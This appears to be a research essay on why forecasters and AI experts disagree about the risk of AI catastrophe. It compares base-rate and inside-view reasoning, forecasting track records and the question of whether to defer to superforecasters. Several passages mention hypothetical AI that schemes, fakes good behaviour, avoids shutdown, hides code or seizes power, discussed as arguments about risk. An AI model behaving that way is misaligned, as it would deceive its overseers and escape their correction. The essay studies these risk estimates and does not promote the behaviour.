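Comparing only the people with the highest and lowest estimates makes any link between estimates and reasoning look stronger. Suppose the correlation between reliance on base rates and low estimates is only 0.2, and both follow a bell curve. If you split everyone at the median estimate, the lower half will rely on base rates about 0.3 standard deviations more than the upper half, on average. The difference rises to 0.7 if you compare only the lowest and highest tenths.

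FRI also recruited the two groups differently. The skeptics came from the XPT, and nine of the eleven were superforecasters. For the concerned group, FRI started with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, and then searched more widely among AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew about AI. Superforecasters and safety researchers might well reason differently even if their reasoning had nothing to do with their estimates.

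The XPT did not select participants by their estimates, but its two groups also came from different communities. According to a reader's comment on the results, which cited the full report, 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and many of its members consider AI a leading danger to humanity.

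A community that makes up a minority of a group can still move the group's median a long way. Suppose 42% of a group all give high figures because of the community's influence, and the other 58% answer exactly as superforecasters do. The group's median will then be at the 86th percentile of the superforecasters' answers. The 42% figure covers experts in every field, so the share among AI experts may be different. Comparing AI experts who had attended meetups with those who hadn't would be more informative, though some attendees probably went because they were already worried about AI.

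The 2023 study gives some idea of how community might matter. FRI asked participants how their estimates would change if, by 2030, at least three of five named alignment researchers (who study how to make AI systems do what people intend) had halved their own estimates. This was one of the most informative questions for the concerned group, but the answer would not change the median skeptic's estimate. The skeptics would learn most from finding out that superforecasters had become more worried.

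Rosenberg and colleagues think it more likely that participants saw a change of mind among people they trust as a sign of new evidence than that they simply planned to copy their peers. Even if that is right, people's communities affect whose judgment they treat as evidence, and this can keep two groups in disagreement however much either relies on base rates.

### Anchoring on published figures

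The reader who raised the meetups also suggested that the experts had *anchored* on earlier estimates, meaning they started from a number they had seen and didn't move far enough from it. The XPT's background material on AI listed seven earlier forecasts and surveys, and four of them gave 5%. The AI experts' median for extinction by 2100 stayed within two percentage points of 5%.

People's estimates can be very sensitive to numbers they have just seen. The same reader pointed to a survey of the public in which the median estimate of existential risk was 5% with one wording and 1 in 15 million with another. The second wording used different example probabilities or asked for odds instead of percentages.

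But anchoring doesn't easily explain the gap between superforecasters and experts, because both groups had access to the same list. If everyone had stayed close to 5%, they would have agreed. The superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% is less than a tenth of that, so anchoring could explain the gap only if they resisted the anchor much better than the experts did.

Anchoring may have made the gap smaller. One participant, who had put extinction from AI at 22%, thought others had treated the published estimates from Ord and Carlsmith as the most pessimistic respectable opinion and didn't want to seem crazier by going higher. Another recalled that roughly an eighth of their group had borrowed Carlsmith's steps and filled in their own numbers. These forecasters took the structure of their reasoning from Carlsmith, so a rationale full of causal steps doesn't always show that its author prefers to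 reason that way.

### When people expect AI to take over

The two groups in 2023 agreed that powerful AI would probably exist by 2100, but they disagreed about when it would displace humans as the main force determining the future. The median concerned participant said 2045. The median skeptic said 2450, and three of the eleven skeptics said it would never happen.

The study's main question covered only the years up to 2100. FRI also asked about a wider set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years: extinction caused by AI, a halving of the population, or a fall in average well-being below 4 on a ten-point scale.

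| Period | Concerned participants | Skeptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| At any time before 3023 | 40% | 30% |

These are medians, so the figures for the separate periods may not add up to the total. If the skeptics had kept their total of 30% but spread it over time as the concerned group did, they would have given about 26% before 2100. For this broad set of outcomes, timing could therefore account for most of the gap.

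Differences in timing can't explain the gap on extinction. The median concerned participant gave a 12% chance that AI would intentionally cause human extinction by 2100, and the median skeptic gave 0.02%, a factor of 600. Moving the skeptics' broader risk forward in time made it about three and a half times as large. An adjustment of that size would raise their extinction estimate only to 0.07%. In the XPT, a large gap also remained when forecasters assumed that AGI would arrive by 2070.

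The skeptics' late dates came from both base rates and inside-view arguments. Some skeptics cited how slowly people had adopted earlier technologies, or compared AI with self-driving cars, where the last few difficult tasks held up the rest. Others thought that AI would need advanced robots to gain power over physical resources, and that its physical abilities would lag behind its cognitive ones. To the extent that the dates came from past technologies, timing is part of the effect of base rates rather than a competing explanation for the low estimates.

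### Knowledge of AI safety, and personality

Perhaps people give low estimates because they haven't heard the arguments for high ones. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, most of them academic researchers, about their beliefs and their familiarity with four technical terms from machine learning and four from AI safety. One of the safety terms was *instrumental convergence*, the prediction that AI systems with very different goals would pursue the same subgoals, such as gaining resources and avoiding shutdown. About 63% of the experts had never heard of it or knew only its name.

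The experts least familiar with the safety terms were also the least concerned about catastrophe. Field suggests that this lack of knowledge influences how people assess the risk. But concern could instead lead to familiarity, since people who worry about AI have more reason to read about AI safety. The survey included only about ten safety researchers, mostly from one fellowship program. They knew the terms and strongly disagreed that people overstate catastrophic risks, so this small group may account for some of the correlation. The response rate was only 10%, and people interested in the subject may have been more willing to reply.

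Field also found two clusters of beliefs. In one, experts saw future AI as a tool that has no goals of its own and that its owners could always turn off. In the other, they expected advanced AI to develop drives for control and self-preservation, and thought of it as more like a species than a piece of software. These views resemble two of the reference classes that forecasters use for AI. Experts in both clusters had a comparison in mind, so they may have differed more in which comparison they chose than in whether they relied on one. But Field measured agreement with statements and didn't ask how the experts had arrived at their beliefs.

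The 2023 study is a stronger test of how much knowledge matters, because FRI made sure that the skeptics were exposed to the arguments. They read a series of essays on why this century might be the most important in history, and most of them attended question sessions with specialists in AI risk. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, compared with 31 for the median concerned participant, and each side could summarize the other's arguments well. Even so, the skeptics' median estimate hardly moved. FRI had chosen people who still gave low figures after the XPT, so it may already have excluded anyone the arguments easily persuaded. But ignorance can't be the main reason these particular skeptics gave low estimates.

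The concerned side may also have gaps in its technical knowledge. Someone who took part in both FRI studies complained that most of the concerned participants in the XPT had only a surface-level understanding of machine learning. In Field's survey, the most concerned experts were slightly less familiar with the machine learning terms than the others.

There is much less evidence on personality. Rosenberg and colleagues noticed that skeptics spent longer on each question, met more deadlines and answered more emails, and suggested the skeptics might be more conscientious. Some early reviewers guessed that the concerned participants were more open to new experience. FRI didn't give anyone a personality test, and most of the skeptics were experienced forecasters used to tournament deadlines.

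### The reasoning of podcast guests

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, examined arguments from people who weren't taking part in a forecasting study. They used several language models to extract the arguments about AI that guests made on Lex Fridman's interview podcast between 2018 and early 2026. This produced 1,943 conclusions, each with a chain of supporting premises. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the chains and accepted 196 without reservation.

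The language models sorted the premises into five types. Koçak and colleagues compared the premises behind optimistic and pessimistic conclusions on the same topics and found no significant difference in the mix of types. Factual premises, which would include most base rates, made up almost the same share of both groups. If optimists relied heavily on the historical record and pessimists hardly used it, you would expect optimists to have a larger share of factual premises.

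However, the factual category covers any statement about the present or the past. It includes both the claim that countermeasures have followed technological breakthroughs throughout history and the claim that developers train AI systems on internet-connected computers. An optimist who cited five historical patterns and a pessimist who cited five facts about today's AI would get the same score. The result is evidence against the idea that one side cites facts while the other speculates, but it can't show whether optimists rely more on base rates.

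Pessimistic conclusions rested on slightly more premises than optimistic ones, an average of 5.85 compared with 5.47. Koçak and colleagues suggest that pessimists may have felt they had to argue their case more fully. The difference might also reflect the greater trust in long arguments that concerned participants showed in the 2023 study. But the difference is small, and an argument with more premises doesn't always have more steps, because several premises can support the same conclusion separately.

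Next, the researchers paired optimistic and pessimistic arguments about extinction and looked for conflicts between them. They called a disagreement a *root* if it would remain after any other disagreement was settled. The examples in the table come from guests' arguments.

| Type of premise | Example | Share of premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | Countermeasures have always followed breakthroughs | 38.6% | 19.0% |
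| Causal | A system that rewrites itself can hide code elsewhere | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecast | Superintelligence will emerge gradually | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Evaluative | Extraordinary claims require extraordinary proof | 16.6% | 11.1% |
| Definitional | Controlling superintelligence forever is like building a perpetual safety machine | 5.5% | 4.0% |

Two-thirds of the root disagreements were about causes and forecasts, although fewer than two-fifths of the premises were. Guests rarely disagreed about facts, relative to how often they cited them.

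But arguments over base rates can fall under several of these headings. Yann LeCun, an AI researcher who thinks the danger is overstated, argued that countermeasures have always followed new technologies. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks nobody can guarantee control of superintelligence, argued that an existential disaster leaves no second chance. This disagreement is about whether the old cases belong in the same reference class as AI, though Koçak and colleagues classed it as factual. LeCun also compared AI to jet engines, which engineers made safer over decades, while Yampolskiy compared permanent control of AI to a perpetual motion machine. Koçak and colleagues classed this second disagreement as one about causes.

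### People who break the pattern

LeCun reaches a very low estimate, which Field describes as effectively zero, mostly by reasoning about how AI will work. He expects developers to build systems as smart as a cat before anything smarter, adding safeguards at each stage. He thinks people want to dominate each other because they are a social species, and sees no reason for developers to give AI the same drive. If some systems do go rogue, he expects people to use good ones against them. He also supports this account by appealing to jet engines and past countermeasures.

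Yampolskiy's estimate is 99%, and he too combines mechanism with history. His argument about systems that rewrite themselves is an inside view, but part of his case relies on the premise that no complex program has ever stayed free of bugs indefinitely. He didn't state this premise; Koçak and colleagues used models to infer it from the rest of what he said. Taken as a base rate, it gives a failure rate of 100%.

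Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, two AI researchers, are clearer examples of people who reason from mechanisms to a low estimate. In their 2023 essay *AI Is Easy to Control*, they put the chance of an AI takeover at about 1%. They point out that developers can read and change every number inside a neural network, which nobody can do with a human brain, and that training adjusts those numbers directly toward the behavior developers want. They also expect AI systems to learn human values early, because the training data is full of moral judgments.

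People often argue that trained AI systems will probably turn out to be scheming, because many more possible goals would lead a system to fake good behavior than to behave well sincerely. In 2024 Belrose and Pope objected that the same kind of counting would predict that neural networks fail on new data, because far more functions fit the training data and fail elsewhere than succeed on both. Networks often do well on new data, so counting possibilities is a poor guide to what training produces. The objection also applies to some skeptics in the 2023 study, who argued that AI probably wouldn't want to kill everyone because few of its possible goals would require it.

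Other skeptics in that study also reasoned about mechanisms. One argued that deception uses resources and makes a system more complicated, so a deceptive system is unlikely to perform as well as an honest one. This participant also expected people to catch any deceptive system before it became superintelligent.

The concerned participant who compared humanity's prospects with those of other mammals gave about a 60% chance of extinction, without relying on any particular account of how it would happen. Others extended recent trends in computing power and efficiency, which is also an argument from past cases, and concluded that AI would soon become far more powerful.

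Some people give low estimates without much of either kind of reasoning. The investor Marc Andreessen argued on the podcast that claims about AI destroying humanity are unfalsifiable and self-contradictory. He rejected the theory without counting similar cases or describing how AI would develop.

These people show that reliance on base rates isn't necessary for a low estimate and doesn't guarantee one. There could still be a general tendency, since even a fairly strong correlation leaves many exceptions. If reliance on base rates had a correlation of 0.5 with lower estimates, and both followed a bell curve, a third of people would still either rely on base rates more than the median person and give a higher estimate, or rely on them less and give a lower one.

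## Which way of reasoning has forecast better?

Base-rate forecasts have a good record on ordinary questions, such as what a railway will cost. On AI, most forecasters since 2022 have expected too little progress, and superforecasters have usually been further off than AI experts. Nobody has a record of forecasting AI catastrophes, because none has happened.

### Railways, world politics and nuclear weapons

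The best evidence for using reference classes comes from construction. In 2002 the planning researcher Bent Flyvbjerg and two colleagues compared the forecast and actual costs of 258 roads, railways, bridges and tunnels built in 20 countries over about seventy years. Nearly nine in ten went over budget. The average overrun was 45% for rail, 34% for bridges and tunnels, and 20% for roads, and the forecasts had not improved over time.

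Flyvbjerg turned such records into a method called reference class forecasting. The planner looks up how far similar projects overran, then raises the new estimate until the chance of exceeding it is acceptably low. Under guidance he helped write for the British government in 2004, a railway planner had to add 40% to the cost estimate to have an even chance of staying within budget, and 57% to have an 80% chance. In 2016 Jordy Batselier and Mario Vanhoucke tested the method on real projects against standard techniques that work from a project's own plan, and it forecast both cost and duration more accurately.

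But Flyvbjerg also thought many planners had deliberately lowered their estimates to win approval. Those estimates are weak evidence about how well people forecast from a project's details when they are trying to be accurate.

The forecasters in Tetlock's tournaments were trying to be accurate. In 2016 Welton Chang and colleagues reported on four years of a tournament about world politics, funded by the US intelligence community. They had randomly assigned some forecasters to less than an hour of training, which taught them to look for comparison classes, among other techniques. The trained forecasters' Brier scores were 6% to 11% better, so someone who would have scored 0.20 without training would have scored 0.18 or 0.19 with it. The experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from comparison classes alone. Forecasters also tended to be more accurate when their written reasons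 used comparison classes, but better forecasters may simply be more likely to look for them.

Most of those questions closed within about a year. In 2023 Tetlock and colleagues published a much longer test, using 5-, 10- and 25-year predictions that experts had made in 1988 and 1997 about which countries would acquire nuclear weapons and which would see their borders change. Specialists in nuclear proliferation beat both generalists and simple extrapolation from base rates, but specialists did no better than generalists at predicting border changes. The difference may arise because a nuclear weapons program takes years and leaves signs that a specialist can recognize. Knowledge of the particular case can therefore beat a base rate even over decades, at least when the process is slow and specialists have seen it before.

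### The 2022 forecasts that have resolved

By mid-2025, 38 of the XPT's questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports the probabilities participants had given to four AI results that later occurred.

| AI result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
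| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups did badly. If we treat each result as a yes-or-no question, the experts' figures give a Brier score of 0.58 and the superforecasters' give 0.82. Answering 50% every time would have given 0.25.

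Experts also expected faster change in climate technology, but there it made them less accurate. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram. The median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had predicted 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. Experts may tend to expect a lot from the technologies they study, which made their forecasts more accurate only for AI. Across all resolved questions, the most and least accurate groups in the tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, which could be due to chance.

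The Forecasting Research Institute also scored two simple algorithms, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. These are as close as anything in the tournament to a pure outside view. Individual superforecasters and experts failed to beat either algorithm. Taking the median of many people's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which was perhaps enough to beat the no-change algorithm but not the trend algorithm.

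This is a good result for base rates, but the questions favored them, since many were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. The no-change algorithm must have failed on the AI benchmarks, where scores rose sharply. The superforecasters' record also isn't the same as the record of base rates, because a person who mechanically extended every trend would have done at least as well as a typical superforecaster.

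The Forecasting Research Institute divided XPT participants into four groups by their accuracy on the resolved questions and found that the more accurate groups did not give consistently lower or higher estimates of existential risk. The correlations between accuracy and estimates of the various risks were all close to zero. A consistent difference would have been some reason to trust the accurate forecasters' estimates. The test is weak, because 38 questions on subjects as different as hydrogen and bioweapons measure a person's skill only roughly, which can hide a real correlation. Still, neither skeptics nor worriers can cite the XPT to show that people who agree with them forecast better.

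### Forecasts of AI progress since then

Forecasters also underestimated AI outside the XPT. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes an experiment in which the researcher Jacob Steinhardt tracked forecasts of benchmark scores from 2021 to 2023. AI experts and superforecasters both predicted scores that were too low, and the actual scores were near the top of the range they had thought possible.

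Forecasters have underestimated some aspects of AI progress but not others. According to an analysis published by Open Philanthropy, forecasts in a Metaculus tournament were too low for benchmarks but too high for computing power, counts of research papers and, to a lesser extent, economic indicators. Some benchmark forecasts have been good. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that the median respondent to one survey predicted a score of 40% on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, and the best result was 40.7%. The same respondents were 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skill.

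In June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute began the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Late that year, the median expert predicted that the best AI system would solve 14% of a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that an OpenAI model reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that the set contained only 15 problems, so the model had solved five, and that earlier models had solved three between them. The forecast was still too low, but the jump was smaller than the percentages make it seem.

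The most recent review is Benjamin Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). Todd, who writes about AI and is a member of the panel, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated the results most, and AI experts underestimated them by less. Only the leaders of AI companies tended to be too optimistic, and only slightly. In a December 2024 survey, more than a thousand AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a mathematics problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems, which carry a million dollars each. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026.

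Todd's errors show that even a careful person can extend a trend and get it wrong. Progress had sped up in 2024, and by early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster trend would last or the older, slower one would return. He often forecast halfway between the two, but the faster trend continued. He also misread the shape of the curve. On many benchmarks, going from 2% to 4% takes about as much progress as going from 10% to 20%, so someone who sees a rise from 2% to 4% and then predicts one from 10% to 12% will be far too low. Both errors came from choosing the wrong pattern in past data, and someone with no theory of AI could have chosen a better one.

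One of the more accurate forecasts in Todd's review, *AI 2027*, took a detailed inside view. This 2025 scenario by Kokotajlo and others describes month by month how AI might come to automate its own development. The AI Futures Project, the group behind it, estimates that events have moved 70% to 90% as fast as in the scenario. The scenario underestimated revenue, though. It had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion. A single success is limited evidence for a method, particularly since the later and more dramatic parts of the scenario haven't been tested. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* also shows that two of the scenario's forecasters, Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, moved their dates for AGI later during 2025 and then earlier again in 2026.

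By spring 2026, superforecasters no longer expected advanced AI later than experts did. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published that June, asked when AI would outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median superforecaster said 2047 and the median expert said 2050. In 2022, superforecasters had expected advanced AI 14 years later than experts did, although the institute defined advanced AI differently then.

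The 2026 dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median member of each group thought was 80% likely. The overall chance therefore reaches 50% when the conditional probability reaches 62.5%, because 0.8 × 0.625 is 0.5. The median expert gave conditional probabilities of 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, so the overall chance reaches 50% sometime in the late 2050s.

Superforecasters had also raised their expectations more than experts had. In summer 2025 and again nine months later, FRI asked 264 people where AI would rank by 2040 on a ten-point scale of technological importance, on which credit cards are a 7, electricity is an 8 and agriculture is a 9. The superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06, which cut the gap between them by about half.

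### Risk estimates in 2026

People can expect more from AI without fearing it more. In the same survey, 70% of superforecasters thought AI would have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 58% of experts.

Superforecasters expect AI to cause serious harm. In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how likely AI was to cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median superforecaster said 70%, the median expert said 62% and the public said 35%. Forecasters most often expected such an event to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduced into critical infrastructure.

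The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) puts experts' median estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity at 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100. FRI's summary of the survey gives medians for this question only for experts. In the 2022 XPT, the AI experts said 12% by 2100 and the superforecasters about 2%. The 2026 experts' estimate for 2100 was much lower than the 2022 experts', despite years of faster progress than almost anyone had predicted. But the two panels were made up of different people, and the newer one includes economists and policy researchers, so the lower figure doesn't show that anyone became less worried.

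The surveys also don't show whether tests that reveal dangerous abilities have changed superforecasters' estimates of catastrophe. Some panelists treated Anthropic's decision to withhold its Mythos model as evidence that AI had become dangerous, but they used it to predict that governments would soon restrict a model's release. When FRI asked about catastrophe, panelists disagreed about whether a smaller disaster would frighten governments into imposing protections before anything could kill a tenth of humanity.

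Forecasters with strong records can also give high estimates. In a set of forecasts by Samotsvety (2024), the forecasting group that had reviewed Carlsmith's report, one member gave a 40% chance of superintelligence within ten years. This member gave a 70% chance that AI would cause a million deaths if superintelligence arrived and a 20% chance if it didn't, counting wars fought with AI. Together, those figures imply a 40% chance of a million deaths.

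AI systems now make such forecasts too. In July 2026, an AI model matched superforecasters on FRI's benchmark of forecasting questions. In September, FRI asked four leading models for the chance of an AI catastrophe. Their median estimates were 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100, more than twice the human experts' figures. The models' estimates for 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, writes that researchers still need to learn how the models' success declines on unusual kinds of questions. The evidence about human forecasters doesn't show this either.

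### Should anyone defer to superforecasters about AI?

Thomas Larsen, another co-author of *AI 2027*, argues that superforecasters' opinions about AI risk should have almost no effect on anyone else's. In his view, you should defer to people who have a good record in the exact field, or whose profession selects strongly for being right, as mathematics does. You might also defer to someone who keeps changing your mind with arguments you can check, or who is honest and much more intelligent than you are. He thinks superforecasters meet none of these conditions on AI.

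Larsen judges superforecasters' record by their forecasts of AI benchmarks. He anticipates the objection that benchmarks don't measure AI's effects on the world. He knew of no systematic forecasts of something like revenue, but doubts superforecasters would have done much better on it. Todd's review partly fills this gap by reporting that superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026. The two companies had passed $100 billion by July.

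The way superforecasters are selected also gives little assurance that they can forecast AI well. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), some of the superforecasters on FRI's panel qualified through a public site for geopolitical forecasts, and most through an earlier tournament. Larsen found the few he had talked to smart and reasonable, but he thought they knew little about AI. They mostly told him that new technologies rarely cause extinction. He gives that argument little weight because he thinks superintelligence would be much like a new and smarter species.

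A former Metaculus employee agreed with Larsen and said they had often found professional forecasters unfamiliar with the arguments for AI risk and unwilling to discuss them. But the skeptics in FRI's 2023 study knew the arguments well and still gave low estimates.

One person who replied to Larsen accepted that the benchmark results count against superforecasters but questioned how much. They argued that AI risk depends on what AI can do, how it is regulated and how quickly people adopt it, and that nobody has a proven record in all three. An "expert" in such a field may just be someone with strong opinions. If nobody can check who is right, that weakens Larsen's inside view as much as the superforecasters' estimates, and combining several fairly independent opinions is probably better than trusting one. The critic also thought that AI safety researchers were as prone to groupthink as anyone,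 since their community influences which objections they hear.

The critic also called Larsen's argument circular, because Larsen dismisses superforecasters for reasoning badly about AI but judges their reasoning by his own views about AI. Larsen answered that checking people's arguments against your own understanding is a good way to decide whom to trust. He also denied that arguments about AI make base rates obsolete. He thinks most of the disagreement is about which base rate to use, and that a new species is a better comparison for AI than an ordinary technology.

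Larsen's answer justifies him in keeping his view, but it gives an undecided reader no extra reason to share it. If you find his argument about species convincing, you have already taken it into account, and the fact that superforecasters reject it doesn't make it stronger. The forecasting record is different because people on both sides can check it.

The critic proposed starting from the superforecasters' view, moving toward people with better records, and working out how far to move. The distance can be roughly calculated from the XPT, where the experts gave the four AI results between 2.2 and 3.7 times as much probability as the superforecasters did. If the results were independent, you would multiply the four ratios, and the evidence would favor the experts by about 65 to 1. But all four results came from the same unexpected improvement in language models. If you count them as a single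 surprise, the evidence favors the experts by only about 3 to 1.

If you give 90% weight to the superforecasters' 0.38% chance of extinction from AI by 2100 and 10% to the AI experts' 3%, your own estimate is about 0.6%. Evidence favoring the experts by 3 to 1 raises it to 1.0%, and evidence favoring them by 65 to 1 raises it to 2.7%. How much the benchmarks should change your mind depends heavily on whether you think the superforecasters' errors on them amount to one mistake or four. The calculation also assumes that whoever understands AI progress better also understands extinction risk better, and this is the assumption that most needs evidence.

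### From benchmark scores to extinction

The errors about progress count against using earlier AI booms as a base rate. Superforecasters who expected the boom of 2022 to disappoint, as those had, were wrong. Anyone whose estimate of the risk was low because they expected AI to remain weak should now raise it.

Two of FRI's surveys suggest how much forecasters would raise their estimates of risk if they expected faster AI progress. In the survey after the XPT, the superforecasters' median estimate of the chance of extinction rose from 0.225% to 1% when they assumed AGI by 2070. The 2026 experts gave a 5% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100, and 10% if AI matched or surpassed the best humans at both mental and physical tasks by 2030. These answers imply that correcting an error about progress might multiply the risk by two to four, which is far less than the gap in the 2023 study, where the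 median estimates differed by a factor of more than 160.

The rest of the disagreement is about what powerful AI would do and whether people could stop it, and benchmark scores don't test either. A superforecaster can be badly wrong about how AI would perform at the Mathematical Olympiad and still be right that governments would react in time to a trillion-dollar disaster. An AI researcher who predicted that AI would win a medal there may have no special knowledge of how governments behave.

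Skeptics can also point to a forecast that has held up. Todd notes that most forecasters, himself included, expected AI to have no large effect on economic output or employment by now, and it hasn't. This fits the skeptics' view that the world changes slowly even when technology changes quickly. But the forecast covers only a few years, and an AI system might be able to seize power without first transforming the economy.

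Tetlock usually settles such arguments by defining the event, setting a deadline and waiting. Harford (2026) observes in *The problem with P(doom)* that this works poorly when the event is human extinction. It also works poorly for smaller catastrophes. If AI hasn't killed a tenth of humanity by 2030, the XPT's superforecasters will have assigned that outcome a probability of 99.99% and its AI experts 99.65%, which favors the superforecasters by a ratio of only 1.003. If no such catastrophe happens this century, the ratio will still be just 1.11.

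Harford sees more promise in forecasts of smaller losses, because people can observe those losses and may learn something from them about the larger risks. But superforecasters and experts give similar answers about an AI accident that kills 50 people, so such an accident wouldn't show which group reasons better about extinction. They disagree more about whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by 2030 that AGI exists. In the XPT, superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%. That question will have a clear answer in a few years, but it is another question about AI progress.

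## Is the difference one of belief or of method?

Two people who give different probabilities for the same event may hold different beliefs or use different methods. In a *belief difference*, they agree about what counts as evidence and how strong it is, but start from different probabilities or know different facts. For example, two doctors may disagree about a diagnosis until they talk, because only one knows that the patient has just returned from the tropics. In a *method difference*, people disagree about what counts as evidence. If one of the doctors also rejects any diagnosis without a laboratory test, they may still disagree after sharing what they know.

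Rosenberg and colleagues thought the two groups' different levels of trust in theoretical arguments reflected a disagreement that went beyond AI. One skeptic seemed to be stating a general rule about evidence when they told a concerned participant that "reality usually overwhelms theory", except perhaps when the theory is well grounded in mathematics.

### Distrust of arguments as a belief

A Bayesian, someone who treats learning as the revision of probabilities, can reply that the rule of distrusting long arguments about the future is itself a belief. Skeptics who follow it think that such arguments seldom prove right, which is an estimate of a frequency. In effect, they take the outside view of arguments instead of technologies, and people could in principle check their estimate by counting how many such arguments have proved right.

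To see how low that estimate would have to be, let *w* be a person's trust in the theoretical argument for AI catastrophe, meaning the probability they give to its being sound. Suppose the argument implies a 25% chance of existential catastrophe by 2100 if it is sound, and the person would otherwise say 0.1%. Their estimate is then

*w* × 25% + (1 − *w*) × 0.1%

These inputs are only illustrative. They are the two groups' median estimates at the start of the 2023 study, and nobody asked the participants how much they trusted the argument.

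| Trust in the argument (*w*) | Estimate of the risk |
|---|---|
| 0.08% | 0.12% |
| 1% | 0.35% |
| 10% | 2.6% |
| 50% | 12.6% |
| 80% | 20% |

The estimates in the first and last rows are the medians at the end of the study. To reach 0.12% through distrust alone, a skeptic would have to think that only about one such argument in 1,250 is sound. Under Laplace's rule, someone would reach that figure after seeing nearly 1,250 of these arguments fail and none succeed. A lower starting point doesn't help much, because even a skeptic who would say zero without the argument could give it at most a 0.5% chance of being sound.

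The skeptics probably also rejected parts of the argument. If a skeptic has 10% trust in this kind of reasoning but thinks that, done properly, it leads to a risk of 0.3% instead of 25%, the formula gives 0.12% without requiring extreme distrust. One skeptic put the chance that a superintelligent AI would seek human extinction at 15%, suspected that a few other skeptics would find this too high, and doubted that superintelligence would arrive by 2100. Skeptics would have no need to rate these steps if they dismissed the argument merely because it is theoretical.

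The concerned participants may not have needed 80% trust either. If the argument implied a 60% risk, one-third trust would be enough for an estimate of 20%. One of them also denied that the argument was long. In this person's version, people are trying to build something powerful enough to kill everyone, they seem to be making progress, and they don't know how to control what it would want. Someone who accepts this version can distrust long arguments and still be worried.

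### Ignoring an argument you cannot refute

Skeptics can defend low trust without a list of 1,250 failures. In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2013, reposted in 2019), Alexander recalls reading books by the pseudohistorian Immanuel Velikovsky when he was young, which seemed obviously correct. Then he read the rebuttals, which seemed just as obviously correct, and then the replies to the rebuttals, which convinced him that Velikovsky was right after all.

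He escaped by reading other cranks. Several were nearly as persuasive as Velikovsky, but their theories contradicted each other. Noah's flood can't be a memory of both the fall of Atlantis and a change in the Earth's orbit. Since most of the arguments that had convinced him must be false, he decided that he was a poor judge of ancient history and accepted what professors of archaeology believe. If someone now shows him a good argument that they are wrong, he will agree that it makes sense but won't change his mind.

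Alexander calls this the correct Bayesian response when false arguments sound as convincing as true ones. In Bayesian terms, you multiply your odds on a claim by the ratio

(chance of hearing an argument this convincing if the claim is true) ÷ (chance of hearing one if it is false)

If the two chances are equal, the ratio is 1 and your odds don't change. Moving from a 0.1% risk of catastrophe to 20% requires a ratio of about 250, while the median skeptic's move from 0.1% to 0.12% requires a ratio of only 1.2.

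This is a good reason for people who can't judge an argument to keep their starting estimate, but it doesn't determine what that estimate should be. If a skeptic begins with 1% trust in the argument for AI catastrophe and learns nothing from hearing it, their trust stays at 1% and their estimate at 0.35%. A concerned participant could use the same rule to ignore every argument from the skeptics and stay at 25%.

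Alexander also limits the rule to notoriously deceptive arguments in fields he knows little about, and says he trusts his own reasoning in most other cases. But the typical skeptic in the 2023 study had spent 80 hours on the project. Alexander could also rely on specialists in ancient history. A forecaster who did the same for AI might adopt the AI experts' median from the XPT, which was 3% for extinction. That is 25 times the skeptics' final figure for existential catastrophe.

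Doctors are his example of people who use this caution well, because they wait for repeated trials and reviews instead of acting on a new study just because it is plausible. He mentions a complaint that 50% to 90% of medical studies are wrong. Someone who relied only on that figure would place 10% to 50% trust in a new study. The same trust in the argument about AI would put the risk between 2.6% and 12.6%. The argument may well deserve less trust than a medical study, since no trial supports it, but a trust of 0.08% goes far beyond ordinary scientific caution.

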